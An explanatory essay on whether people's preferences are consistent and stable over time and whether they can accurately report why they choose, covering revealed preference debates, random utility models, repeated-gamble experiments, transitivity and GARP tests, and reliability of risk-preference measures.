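# How well people know what they want and why: the stability of preferences and the accuracy of self-report

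## What would it be to know what you want, and why?

A preference is a disposition to favour one option over another. Economists use preferences to explain and predict what people buy, some philosophers use them to define well-being, and pollsters, doctors and shops ask people about them. Often they also ask for a reason, and then treat the answers as facts about the person, like her height or address. Whether they should depends partly on how settled and lasting people's preferences are, and partly on how well people can tell what moved them.

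Take a small case. Nora has seen two flats at the same rent. She signs the lease for flat A, turns down flat B, and tells a friend that the light decided it. The friend will probably come away believing four things:

1. Nora chose A.
2. She prefers A to B.
3. She will prefer A next year as well.
4. The light is what moved her.

Any one of these can be false while the rest are true. The letting agent might have swapped the leases by mistake, so that Nora signed for B believing it was A, even though she prefers A, will go on preferring it, and was moved by the light. Or the sun might have come out during the viewing and led her to sign for A on impulse, although on the whole she favoured B, which is nearer her work. She may come to prefer A after a winter there, in which case the friend is wrong about what she prefers today but right about next year. Or she might prefer A now, then start working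 nights and want a dark bedroom. And she might be wrong only about the light, because she would have taken A even with the blinds down. The agent showed it to her last, and she tends to take the last thing she sees.

### What a preference is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It belongs to someone, ranks one thing against another, and concerns value rather than fact. Because it is comparative, Nora can find both flats dreadful and still prefer A. A choice, by contrast, is the act of taking one option when she could have taken another. Her choices and statements are evidence of her preferences, but either can be unreliable.

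Nora may also have many smaller preferences about the flats, such as for more light, less noise or a shorter walk. Philosophers call these partial preferences, and they call her overall ranking of the flats a total preference. A feature's attribute weight is how much it counts in her choices. On one view, her total preference follows from her partial preferences and their weights. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought instead that deciding largely consists of assigning the weights, which did not exist beforehand. That would make Nora's liking for A a constructed preference, one she formed while answering.

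She may also have no preference at all between the two flats. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes three kinds of missing preference. Sometimes more thought or information would lead the person to exactly one preference, and then it is fair to say that she had a preference to discover. Sometimes it could lead to any of several preferences, with nothing to settle which. And sometimes it would not lead to any, because the person cannot weigh the considerations against each other, as in the entry's example of a choice between losing the pyramids and losing the giant panda. A forced choice produces an answer in all three cases, and the answer does not show which case applies.

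Consistency is agreement among a person's choices at about the same time, including repeats of the same choice. Nora is inconsistent if she takes flat A over B and, ten minutes later, B over A, or if she takes A over B, B over a third flat C, and then C over A. But what counts as the same choice depends on how one describes the options. The entry describes a dinner guest, Erna, who politely declines the last apple in the bowl but would take it if there were an orange beside it. This looks like a reversal, but to Erna "the last piece of fruit" and "one of two pieces" are different things to take. If the options are described finely enough, nobody is ever inconsistent, so a researcher has to fix the description before counting reversals.

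A preference is stable if it persists over weeks, months or years. Stability is separate from consistency. Nora might pick A every time this afternoon and B every time next spring. Or she might pick A more often than B, but not every time, and still do so at the same rate ten years later.

### A pattern in choices, or a cause of them?

Many economists would object to the way the case of Nora separates choosing from preferring. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without appeal to mental states. His proposal gave rise to revealed preference theory. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, distinguishes three things that go by that name: a research programme for deriving utility functions from choice data, a rule that economists should admit only choices as evidence, and a claim that preferences in economics simply are patterns in choice.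 Most of the philosophical dispute is about the last of these. If that claim is correct, "Nora prefers A to B" means that she would take A in certain circumstances where B is available, and no further fact about her mind could make the sentence false.

The rival view, mentalism, is that a preference is a state of mind that helps cause the choice. Its defenders have two standard arguments. The first is that we can't infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the chooser thought she was choosing, as with Nora and the swapped leases. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because he takes it for avocado, an observer who infers that he likes wasabi will make bad predictions about what he eats next. The second is that preferences can cause choices. If preferring A were just choosing A, "she chose A because she preferred it" would mean only that she chose A because she chose A.

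The argument from causes seems the weaker of the two. A long pattern can partly explain a single instance. "She took the bright flat, as she always does" is informative, though it leaves out how the brightness affected her choice.

Dietrich and List (2016) argue in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* that even if choices were the only evidence economists had, their theories could still be about more than choices. Archaeologists, for example, dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, nobody observes electrons directly, but physicists accept them as real because their best theories need them. Dietrich and List think economists have the same reason to accept preferences as real.

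The philosopher Johanna Thoma is among the recent defenders of the pattern view. Her example, which Beck discusses, is someone who drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she wants steady nerves for a meeting. To make the two choices consistent, an economist must assume the drinker ranks items as specific as "tea before an important meeting". Thoma sees little evidence that people form such specific attitudes before they act. Beck answers with functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by their causal roles. On that view, a preference can be real and affect choices even if the person has never spelled it out, and economists need not know how the brain realises it.

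The dispute may hardly matter for forecasting demand for bright flats, but it matters a good deal for the question of how well people know themselves. We can treat Nora's "I prefer A" as a report on her own mind, which may be mistaken, or as a further piece of behaviour, like signing the lease, which may clash with her other behaviour but cannot misdescribe anything in her. Only a report can be accurate or inaccurate, so a study of accuracy has to start from something like the mentalist view. That view is compatible with treating choices as the best evidence available.

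### Two meanings of "why"

Someone who asks "Why did you take A?" may want to know what caused the choice or what counts in its favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates normative reasons, which would justify an action in the eyes of a well-informed and impartial observer, from motivating reasons, which the person takes to favour the action and acts on. The two can coincide, as in Alvarez's (2008) example of someone who eats more spinach because they need iron. The need both justifies eating more spinach and explains why they do it.

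Suppose Nora works from home and gets gloomy in dim rooms. Then light is an excellent reason to take A, whether or not she thought of it at the viewing. If she gives it as her reason, she has justified the choice but may not have explained why she made it. Some causes are not reasons of either kind. The order in which the agent showed the flats might have determined her choice, but it is no reason to take A, and Nora probably wouldn't give it as hers. So a person who answers "why?" by looking for good reasons will tend to overlook such causes, even when answering honestly.

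Introspection is a way of learning about one's own mind that is not open to an outside observer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), philosophers now use the word only for learning about states and processes that are going on now or have just passed. Nora therefore cannot use it to check everything her friend believes. She can only predict what she will prefer next year, and she can read the lease to see which flat she took. She might still learn by introspection whether she prefers A now and whether she chose her flat because of the light.

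Nora might answer both questions without introspection. People can learn about themselves as they learn about others, by watching what they do. The entry's example is someone who concludes that she likes Thai food because she keeps driving across town to get it. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people mostly arrive at explanations of their own behaviour in a similar way. Von Eckhardt (2017), in *Introspection, psychology of*, summarises their view that people who report on what led them from a stimulus to a response draw on an implicit common-sense theory. On this account, Nora knows that people like bright rooms, notices that A is bright, and concludes that she prefers it for that reason. Nisbett and Wilson thought people could know their attitudes with "near certainty", so their argument casts doubt only on Nora's claim about the light, not on her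 claim that she prefers A. Two other psychologists, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, replied with a model of how people produce such reports, and used it to work out when the reports are reliable.

Introspective accuracy, then, is the match between what people report about their choice process and what other evidence shows about it. The name is slightly misleading, because a report can be accurate without any introspection behind it. If light did move Nora, her common-sense guess is correct, and a stranger's guess would have been too. (Why anyone should give her word more weight than the stranger's is a question for theories of self-knowledge.)

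### Why there are only substitutes

Researchers cannot look up Nora's true preference and compare her answers with it, and better instruments would not remove every obstacle. Her actions depend on her beliefs as well as on what she favours, and her answers depend on the question. Dietrich and List also point out that infinitely many utility functions, differing in their zero point and unit, fit the same choices equally well. If "true preference" means the one she would have after calm, error-free thought with all the relevant information, nobody has an easy way to work it out.

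Researchers therefore use substitutes.

- *Repeated choices.* Offer the same pair of flats again, mixed in with others, and count how often she picks A. If she remembers her first answer she may just repeat it.
- *Agreement between methods.* Have her choose, then rate each flat out of ten, then name the highest rent she would pay. If A wins every time, the result is less likely to be a quirk of one procedure.
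- *Fitted models.* Give her dozens of choices between flats that differ in light, rent and distance, find the attribute weights that best reproduce her choices, and compare them with the weights she claims to use. The comparison is only as good as the model.
- *Manipulated causes.* Show half of a large group flat A with the blinds down. If just as many people take it, light was not what moved most of them, whatever they report. This is the most direct test of a claim about causes, but it gives an average for a group, and Nora could be an exception.
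- *Later satisfaction.* Ask her in a year. By then living in A will have had its own effect on her tastes, and she might have been just as happy in B.

The economist John Harsanyi named two of these in 1955. He wrote that we have two indicators of what a situation is worth to someone else, her actual choices and her expressions of satisfaction or dissatisfaction. Each substitute can fail in its own way, so a finding deserves more trust when several agree.

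### A model of choice with noise in it

Anyone who studies repeated choices has to explain how one preference can lead to different choices on different occasions. The usual explanation is the random utility model, in which a person picks the option they like better more often, but not always.

Give each flat a fixed number, its utility, written uA and uB. Each time Nora chooses, add a fresh random amount to both numbers, to stand for mood, attention and whatever else the researcher has not measured. She takes the flat with the higher total. So she takes A unless the noise happens to favour B by more than A's lead, uA - uB. To turn this into a probability one must assume a shape for the noise. A common choice is the extreme-value distribution, a lopsided bell curve, with independent draws for the two flats. The difference between two such draws follows a logistic curve, as notes on the model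 from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, set out. The result is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(uA - uB)))

The economist Daniel McFadden made this into a practical tool for empirical research. He recalled in Access Magazine that he had drawn on earlier work by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce.

Suppose A leads by 1.73. Then exp(-1.73) is about 0.177, and 1/1.177 is about 0.85, so Nora picks A about 85% of the time. She would pick it 50% of the time with no lead, 73% with a lead of 1, and 95% with a lead of 3. We can also calculate the lead from her choices. If she picks A in 85 of 100 trials, the lead is the natural logarithm of 85/15, or about 1.73.

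A's lead of 1.73 is relative to the noise in Nora's choices. The model has no natural unit, so researchers must fix the scale of the noise by convention, and Bierlaire's *Logit with multiple alternatives* sets it to 1. Someone whose preference for A over B is twice as strong, but whose choices are also twice as noisy, will choose A exactly as often as Nora does. A good fit also doesn't prove that she has a preference between the flats. If the researcher always put A on the right side of the screen, a habit of clicking on the right would produce the same 85%.

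The percentage can also describe two different situations. He and Natenzon (2023) note in *Moderate Utility* that econometricians who study demand read it as the share of a population that prefers A, while psychologists and experimental economists read it as the chance that one individual picks A. If each person in a survey chooses once and 85% choose A, the result fits both readings. Perhaps 85% of them would always choose A and the rest always B, or perhaps each of them, like Nora, has an 85% chance of choosing A.

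Telling these apart requires asking the same people again. People with fixed tastes and no noise would all repeat their answers, but Nora might not. If the noise is fresh each time, the chance that she picks A twice is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%, and the chance that she picks B twice is about 2%. In the remaining 26% of cases her two answers conflict, even though her liking for the flats has not changed. A single reversal is therefore weak evidence that she had no preference to begin with.

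## Do people choose the same way when asked the same question twice?

People usually choose the same way twice, but not reliably. When researchers offer the same pair of gambles again, people typically repeat their choice 70% to 90% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose by flipping a coin. Much of this research uses gambles because researchers can state the odds and prizes exactly, offer them again unchanged, and pay people according to their choices.

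### Offering the same gamble again

Frederick Mosteller, a statistician, and Philip Nogee, then a graduate student in psychology, ran one of the earliest such experiments at Harvard in 1949. Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* describes how ten undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard played a version of poker dice for small sums of real money. The experimenters showed a player a hand, stated the odds of beating it and named a prize. The player could refuse the bet or risk five cents on a roll of five dice. The experimenters later repeated the same offer.

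Over some range of prizes, Mosteller and Nogee's players sometimes accepted and sometimes refused the same gamble. If they had known exactly what each gamble was worth to them, they would have refused every prize below some amount and accepted every prize above it. Since the players had no such cutoff, Mosteller and Nogee defined a player as indifferent at the prize he accepted half the time. One undergraduate chose so erratically that they could not draw a utility curve for him.

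Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked people to choose one gamble from each of 100 pairs, and gave them the same pairs again on another occasion. They used the answers to compare expected utility theory, in which people weight the utility of each prize by its probability, with several rival theories. Economists now often cite the data as evidence that people change their answers.

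Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, repeated the questions more often. In their first experiment, 155 people chose between the same 47 pairs of gambles four times in one session, and any two of a person's answers to the same question agreed 80.7% of the time. In the second, 28 people faced 72 pairs twelve times, spread over three days in one week, and agreement was 76.0%. For comparison, they cite 79% from Glöckner and Pachur (2012) and 89.8% from Hey (2001), who compared only successive rounds. Agreement was no higher when the questions came in the same order each time, although they had suspected that changes in order were part of the reason people change their answers. The variation therefore seems to come mostly from the person.

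In *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023), participants chose between the same 91 pairs of lotteries twice and on average reversed slightly more than 29% of their choices. Yet the more popular lottery changed in only 4 of the 91 pairs, because individual reversals largely cancelled out. The totals alone would therefore make people's choices look much more stable than they were.

In all four of those pairs, the two lotteries had similar expected values (the average payout over many plays). Spicer and colleagues likewise found fewer reversals when the expected values were further apart. Folke and colleagues (2016), in *Explicit representation of confidence informs future value-based decisions*, found that people were more likely to change their minds about a repeated choice if they had reported low confidence the first time. People who decide slowly are also less consistent on average,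 according to *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021). They may be prone to second thoughts, or they may have no settled ranking of the options, in which case the extra time doesn't help.

### What a repeat rate implies

If Nora picks flat A over flat B with probability p each time, and the noise is fresh each time, her two answers agree with probability

p² + (1 - p)²

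If a person independently chooses the same one of two options with probability p = 0.85 each time, their two answers agree about 75% of the time. In the random utility model, agreement is about 91% when flat A's average utility is 3 units higher than the other flat's, but only 61% when it is 1 unit higher.

We can also work backwards from agreement to how predictable Nora is. Imagine a forecaster who knows exactly how often she picks each flat in every pair, but can't foresee the noise on the day. His best policy is to name the flat she picks more often. If she picks that flat with probability m, he is right with probability m, and her own two answers agree with probability a = m² + (1 - m)². Solving for m gives

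m = (1 + √(2a - 1))/2

This formula covers a single pair of flats. Researchers usually have only the average agreement over many pairs, and people who choose in quite different ways can have the same average. Suppose Nora's is 75%. If she is equally noisy about every pair, the formula applies directly and the forecaster is right 85% of the time. But if she is certain about half the pairs and chooses at random on the rest, her agreement is 100% on the first half and 50% on the second, which also averages 75%. The forecaster then gets all the certain pairs right and half of the others, so he is right only 75% of the time.

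These two cases turn out to be the extremes. The formula is concave in a, meaning that its graph bends downwards, so any unevenness between pairs pulls the forecaster's average below the value for equal noise. And he can always score at least a, because he could just repeat Nora's previous answer. So if average agreement is a, the best possible predictor of single choices scores between

a and (1 + √(2a - 1))/2

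Applied to the experiments above, this gives the following limits.

| Experiment | Agreement on repeats | Best predictor scores between |
|---|---|---|
| Hey (2001) | 89.8% | 90% and 95% |
| Spicer and colleagues, four rounds | 80.7% | 81% and 89% |
| Glöckner and Pachur (2012) | 79% | 79% and 88% |
| Spicer and colleagues, twelve rounds | 76.0% | 76% and 86% |
| *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* | about 71% | 71% and 82% |

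The limits depend on some strong assumptions. Each question must have exactly two options. People must not remember their first answer, or they will look more predictable than they are. Their probability of choosing each option must also stay the same between occasions. This wasn't quite true even within a week, as Spicer and colleagues found that agreement fell when the repeats were further apart. In an extreme case, someone whose tastes flipped overnight would never give the same answer twice, but a forecaster who knew about the flip could predict every choice.

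### Preferences that go round in a circle

Comparing a person's answers to different questions can also reveal inconsistencies. Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Someone who instead prefers C to A has no favourite among the three, since for each option there is another she likes better.

The psychologist Amos Tversky set out to produce such circles in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He made five gambles, starting with 7 chances in 24 of winning $5.00. Each later gamble added one chance in 24 and took 25 cents off the prize, so the last gave 11 chances in 24 of winning $4.00. He showed the odds as the shaded part of a disc, which made neighbouring gambles look almost equally likely to win. Tversky expected people to take the larger prize when choosing between neighbours, but to notice the difference in odds between the first and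 last gambles and take the better odds there. From 18 students he picked eight who had leaned this way in a pretest, and had them choose between the gambles in each pair 20 times. By his analysis, most of the eight chose in circles.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) objected in *Transitivity of Preferences* that a circle in someone's most frequent choices doesn't show that she ever had circular preferences. Say Nora is considering three flats, and what she cares about most depends on her mood:

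- A third of the time she cares about light and ranks them A, B, C.
- A third of the time she cares about the commute and ranks them B, C, A.
- A third of the time she cares about noise and ranks them C, A, B.

Each of her rankings is transitive, but she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. If a researcher records only her most frequent choice from each pair, her preferences will seem circular.

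Shifting moods can't explain every pattern, though. A transitive ranking can satisfy at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". So if Nora always chooses according to some transitive ranking, however often it changes, the percentages of the time she makes each of these three choices can't add up to more than 200%. With her moods, they add up to exactly 200%. If she made each choice 85% of the time, the sum would be 255%, which no mixture of transitive rankings could produce.

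Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober tested Tversky's data in this way, along with data from more than 20 other studies of intransitive choice, and found that many of the results fitted a mixture of transitive rankings. This fit does not show that the participants' preferences were transitive. With three options, the test is weak because two-thirds of all possible combinations of percentages would pass. The test is stricter for Tversky's five gambles, because 20 such limits have to hold at once.

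Consistently circular choices also look rare in more recent data. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) gave 308 people in Britain and Germany 15 sets of lotteries, five times each. When the researchers pooled each person's five answers to each question, about half of the people broke transitivity somewhere, but nobody consistently chose p over q, q over r and r over p. Unlike Tversky's, these lotteries weren't designed to tempt people into circular choices, so the result doesn't refute his. It does suggest that people rarely make such choices consistently in ordinary cases.

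### Contradictions between shopping baskets

Outside the laboratory, people seldom face the same choice twice because prices and budgets change, but economists can still check whether their choices contradict each other. Suppose Ravi spends £10 a week on fruit. In week 1, apples cost 50p and pears £1, and he buys 4 apples and 8 pears. In week 2 the prices have swapped, and he buys 10 apples and no pears. He could have afforded either basket in both weeks, so his second choice reverses the preference he showed in the first.

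In week 1 he bought the mixed basket when he could have had the 10 apples for £5, which suggests he prefers the mixed basket. In week 2 he bought the apples when he could have had the mixed basket for £8, which suggests the opposite. He can't be indifferent between them either, if he always likes having more fruit, because each week he could have bought the basket he rejected plus some extra fruit. So no fixed ranking of baskets explains both purchases.

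A set of purchases satisfies the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, if it contains no contradiction of this kind, either between two baskets or through a longer chain of them. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that purchases satisfy GARP if and only if some utility function, one where more is always better, fits them all. GARP is pass or fail, so he later proposed an efficiency index to measure how badly purchases fail it. For a given fraction e, a rejected basket counts as worse only if it cost no more than e times what the shopper spent. The index is the highest e that leaves no contradiction, so a perfectly consistent shopper gets 1. In week 2 Ravi rejected a basket that cost 80% of what he spent. That comparison stops counting once e drops just below 0.8, which removes the contradiction, so his index is 0.8.

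Choi, Kariv and colleagues used this index in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014) to compare how well people make decisions. They asked 1,182 Dutch adults to divide points between two accounts 25 times, at a different exchange rate each time, knowing that only one of the accounts, picked at random, would pay out. Younger, richer and better-educated people were more consistent. Households had 15–19% more wealth on average when the person managing their finances was one standard deviation more consistent, even among people with similar incomes and education. Choi and colleagues concluded that the experiment measures an ability that people use in many areas of life.

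Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, doubts that this index, another name for Afriat's, means what economists often take it to mean. Many papers would describe Ravi, whose purchases are Echenique's own example in different units, as wasting 20% of his money. But if he had bought each basket in the other week, he would have spent £13 instead of £20, a saving of 35%. The index also measures how bad a person's worst contradiction is, and can miss how often they contradict themselves. In another of Echenique's examples, Alice and Bob each have the same two conflicting sets of tastes. Alice acts on the unusual set in one period out of ten and Bob in every second period, yet both score 0.8.

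*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends a more careful reading, in which a score of 0.8 means that, under some utility function, Ravi could never have done as well with less than 80% of what he spent. This seems right about Ravi's purchases, but it doesn't show that the score measures a lasting trait.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested that directly in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* They scored how consistently 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain chose, first in two years of meat and vegetable purchases and then in an experiment much like the Dutch one. The two scores were uncorrelated. In a second experiment, with 302 customers, scores on tasks about risk, sharing and food were moderately correlated. So people who choose consistently in one experiment may tend to do so in others, but this doesn't seem to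 extend to the supermarket, where the season and discounts also affect what they buy. The link with wealth remains, but these results make it harder to interpret.

People can become more consistent without choosing better. In the first experiment by Spicer and colleagues, people gave the same answer to repeated questions more often as the session went on, but they chose the gamble with the higher expected value less often. They increasingly chose the gamble that was less likely to give the worst prize. They may have discovered that they disliked risk, or found a simple rule for getting through 200 questions.

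### Why the answers vary

The most common explanation for inconsistent choices is noisy valuation, which the random utility model assumes. Mezzadri and Woodford (2026), in *Sources of imprecision in integrated value comparisons*, found that people also make errors in the comparison itself. They showed 112 people two sequences of seven numbers, one pair of numbers at a time, and paid them for picking the sequence with the larger total. People did better when the numbers shown together were close in size, even though this didn't change the totals. They all knew they wanted more money but still chose unreliably. The result also counts against simple random utility models, in which an option's value doesn't depend on what it is compared with. However, adding up numbers shown briefly is very different from choosing a flat, so the finding may not apply to choices like that.

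Inattention probably explains less, at least in these experiments. People who aren't paying attention should make mistakes on easy questions as well as hard ones. Spicer and colleagues included a few pairs in which one gamble was plainly better, and excluded the 11 people who didn't reliably choose it. The remaining 155 still changed almost a fifth of their answers. Subtler lapses, such as overlooking one of the prizes, could explain some of these changes.

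Perhaps people reverse their choices because they like both options equally. Dohmen and Gerasimou tested this by treating every lottery that a person ever chose from a set as tied for best. Only 11% of their participants always chose according to one strict ranking. Allowing ties raised this to 26%, so indifference could fully account for the reversals of another 15%, but not for those of most people. Even that 15% may be too high, because the test treats every reversal as a tie. It would count Nora as indifferent, though she takes flat A 85% of the time and clearly prefers it by Mosteller and Nogee's definition. The data also can't always distinguish ties from noise. Of the 68 people whose choices passed Dohmen and Gerasimou's basic checks for random utility, 65 also fitted a single fixed ranking with ties allowed.

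Sometimes people vary their answers on purpose. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017), Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva asked people the same question several times in a row and told them beforehand that it would be repeated. A large majority still gave different answers. Noise is a poor explanation, because anyone who wants to be consistent can repeat the answer they just gave. More likely, some people who can't decide between two gambles would rather spread their choices than commit to one. A researcher who counts their answers and reports a mild preference for the gamble they picked more often has misunderstood what they wanted.

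## Do preferences last over months and years?

Economists often assume that preferences are stable over time. Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed an especially strong version of this in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*: tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They therefore argued that when behaviour changes, economists should look for a change in prices or incomes before they blame a change in tastes.

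Suppose Nora starts working nights and comes to want a dark flat. By the ordinary definition, her preference has changed. Stigler and Becker could reply that she cares about things like sleep and good spirits, and that a flat is only a means of producing them. On this view, her new job has changed how well each flat does that, but her taste for sleep is the same.

Stigler and Becker's main example is music. People who listen to a lot of good music often come to want more of it, which looks like a change of taste. Stigler and Becker treat the enjoyment as something the listener produces out of time and skill. Listening builds up the skill, which they call "consumption capital". For example, a beginner might need four hours to get as much out of music as a practised listener gets in one. As she improves, the same enjoyment takes her less time, so she seeks more of it, just as she might buy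 more apples if they became cheaper. Heroin works the other way, because each dose makes later euphoria harder to produce. A user who is unwilling to do without the euphoria takes more of the drug while getting less from it.

Stigler and Becker admit that their view can't be proved directly, and ask readers to judge it by how useful its explanations are. It is about as hard to refute, because an economist can always suppose that some unmeasured skill or cost has changed. The best counterevidence would be people whose choices changed systematically while their prices, income and experience stayed the same. Most researchers who study stability check only whether the people who are keenest on something this year are still the keenest some years later.

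### What a second measurement can show

Researchers test whether preferences last by measuring the same people twice and correlating the two sets of scores. This correlation, called test-retest reliability, is 1 if people keep exactly the same relative positions and 0 if the first scores don't help predict the second.

Random error lowers this correlation even if nobody changes. If each score is a person's real level plus a fresh random error, then

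reliability = variance of real levels / (variance of real levels + variance of errors)

Suppose people rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Their real levels have a standard deviation of 2 points, and so do the random errors in their answers. Both variances are then 4, and the reliability is 4/8, or 0.5. Answers from two surveys would therefore have a correlation of about 0.5 even if nobody's real level had changed.

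The correlation also depends on how much people differ from each other, because it measures how well those differences last, which is not quite the same as how well anyone's preference lasts. People typically repeat 70% to 90% of their choices between gambles, but that doesn't guarantee a high correlation. If everyone has the same 90% chance of taking the safer of two gambles each time, 82% of people will give the same answer twice, yet the correlation will be zero, because knowing someone's first answer doesn't help to predict their second. And if everyone becomes exactly one point more cautious, the correlation can still be 1 even though everyone has changed.

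### Separating error from change

*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined 358 measures of people's appetite for risk from 33 long-running surveys with 579,114 respondents. For some measures, people describe how willing they are to take risks, in general or in one area of life. For others, they report how often they do risky things, such as drinking alcohol. The rest are behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that may burst.

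From these surveys Bagaïni and colleagues calculated 74,264 retest correlations, over intervals of up to 20 years. To separate error from change they used a model that Anusic and Schimmack had introduced in 2016 for personality traits, self-esteem and well-being. It relies on a difference in timing. Random error lowers the correlation by the same proportion whether the second measurement comes after a month or a decade, while real change lowers it further as the interval grows. So one can trace the curve of correlations back to an interval of zero, where nobody has had time to change, and count whatever is still missing there as error. The formula is

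r = rel × (1 - c × (1 - s^t))

Here rel is the reliability, c is the share of the real differences between people that is open to change, s is how much of that share carries over from one year to the next, and t is the number of years.

Suppose rel = 0.6, c = 0.5 and s = 0.8. The retest correlation is then 0.54 after one year and 0.40 after five, and it eventually levels off at 0.30. After five years, the correlation between people's real levels (the part of the formula that multiplies rel) is still 0.66, so the retest correlation of 0.40 makes people seem to have changed much more than they have.

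These are the reliabilities that Bagaïni and colleagues estimated:

| Kind of measure | Mean reliability | 95% interval | Lowest and highest areas of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-described willingness to take risks | 0.61 | 0.52 to 0.70 | Work 0.52, recreation 0.66 |
| Reported frequency of risky acts | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | Ethics 0.18, smoking 0.91 |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.25 | 0.17 to 0.34 | Insurance 0.21, investment 0.33 |

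About three-quarters of the variation between people on a typical behavioural task is random error, making the tasks less reliable than even measures of mood and emotion. Apart from error, the three kinds of measure showed similar patterns, with some change over the years but also considerable lasting stability. The tasks' low reliability is therefore weak evidence that people's appetite for risk is unstable. Self-descriptions were somewhat less stable than major personality traits, and were most stable in middle age.

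These averages may not carry over to a new survey. The source survey accounted for 18.8% of the variation in the raw retest correlations, more than the area of life (13.5%) or the kind of measure (4.2%). The model also counts short-lived changes as error, even when they are real, as when Nora accurately reports being bold on Monday and timid by Friday.

### Do different measures track the same thing?

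Bagaïni and colleagues found that people who call themselves risk-takers show little tendency to do more risky things or choose riskier lotteries. The average correlation between different kinds of measures was about 0.1 or lower. If people had a single lasting appetite for risk, we would expect these correlations to be stronger.

Noise might be to blame. The errors in one measure have nothing to do with the errors in another, so they add to the variation in each without adding to what the two have in common. This effect, attenuation, follows a simple rule:

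observed correlation = true correlation × √(rel₁ × rel₂)

In *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability of three uncertainty preference measures*, Zhu, Shou and Smithson (2025) give the example of two measures that each have a reliability of 0.5. The observed correlation between them will be only half the true correlation.

For self-descriptions and behavioural tasks, the square root of 0.61 × 0.25 is about 0.39, so the two could not be expected to correlate above 0.39 even if they tracked exactly the same trait. This low limit is a reason for caution about any study that reports a weak link between what people say about risk and what they do in a laboratory. But the observed correlation of 0.1 is well below the limit. Dividing it by 0.39 gives a true correlation of about 0.26. Using the low ends of both intervals in the table gives 0.34, and using the high ends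 gives 0.20.

Noise explains even less of the gap between self-descriptions and reported frequencies. The highest correlation they could show, given that noise, is about 0.60, so an observed correlation of 0.1 implies a true one of only about 0.17. Bagaïni and colleagues also checked whether less reliable measures agreed less with others. Reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed. Whether the two measures were of the same kind and about the same area of life mattered much more.

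Measures of the same kind agreed better, with average correlations of 0.41 for self-descriptions, 0.21 for frequencies and 0.20 for tasks. With reliabilities of 0.25, two tasks can't be expected to correlate above 0.25, so the tasks might be measuring much the same thing, but unreliably. There are two reasons to doubt this. People did the tasks in the same round of a survey, so a passing mood could have pushed their scores on both in the same direction. Zhu and colleagues also cite a study by Frey and colleagues (2017) in which eight behavioural tasks correlated below 0.10 with each other. The retest correlations of those tasks over six months ranged from 0.29 to 0.63, so even the two least reliable could have correlated at 0.29 if they measured the same thing.

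### Why the steadier measure may not be the better one

One vague question about taking risks "in general" gives steadier results than a careful experiment with exact odds. This may seem odd, because longer measures are usually more reliable, and most of the tasks consist of many trials while most of the self-descriptions are a single question. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that people who answer the general question draw on memories of many occasions, so the quirks of each one cancel out. A task measures their behavior on only one occasion. It may also test their arithmetic as much as their willingness to take risks, or control the situation so tightly that their usual tendencies hardly show.

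A self-description can be stable without being true, so stability alone does not show that a measure is valid, meaning that it captures what it is meant to capture. Someone might decide at 25 that she is adventurous and keep saying so for forty years while living more and more cautiously. Reported behaviour can also be stable for reasons other than preference. People who smoke a lot one year probably smoke a lot the next mainly because nicotine is addictive, and someone who never drives dangerously may not own a car.

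A better test is whether a measure predicts something outside the questionnaire, such as hospital visits, investments or arrests. Bagaïni and colleagues report that some self-descriptions of risk-taking have passed such tests, but that few tests have been done. The reliability of 0.61 shows that people describe themselves fairly consistently, but more tests of prediction are needed to show how accurate those descriptions are.

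### Patience, generosity and unknown odds

People often dislike ambiguous gambles, where they don't know the odds, but this dislike seems less stable than their attitude to known risks. Zhu and colleagues cite two studies that compared the two. Duersch and colleagues found that 85% of participants kept the same risk preference over two months, but only 57% kept the same ambiguity preference. Xu and colleagues found retest correlations of 0.46 to 0.61 for risk and 0.29 to 0.32 for ambiguity. Duersch and colleagues thought people changed their answers because they couldn't recall their earlier decisions. If so, risk preferences may also appear stable partly because people remember their earlier answers.

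Patience is harder to retest cleanly because people's answers also depend on their circumstances. Offered £50 today or £60 in a month, someone might take the £50 just before payday and wait for the £60 just after it, even though her attitude to waiting hasn't changed. Stigler and Becker go much further, arguing that stable preferences, consistently applied, leave no room for time preference, the tendency to value a benefit less merely because it comes later. On their view, all apparent impatience comes from people's circumstances. A high retest correlation couldn't refute this view, because circumstances also last. Someone who is short of money this year is likely to be short of it next year, and may take the £50 both times for that reason.

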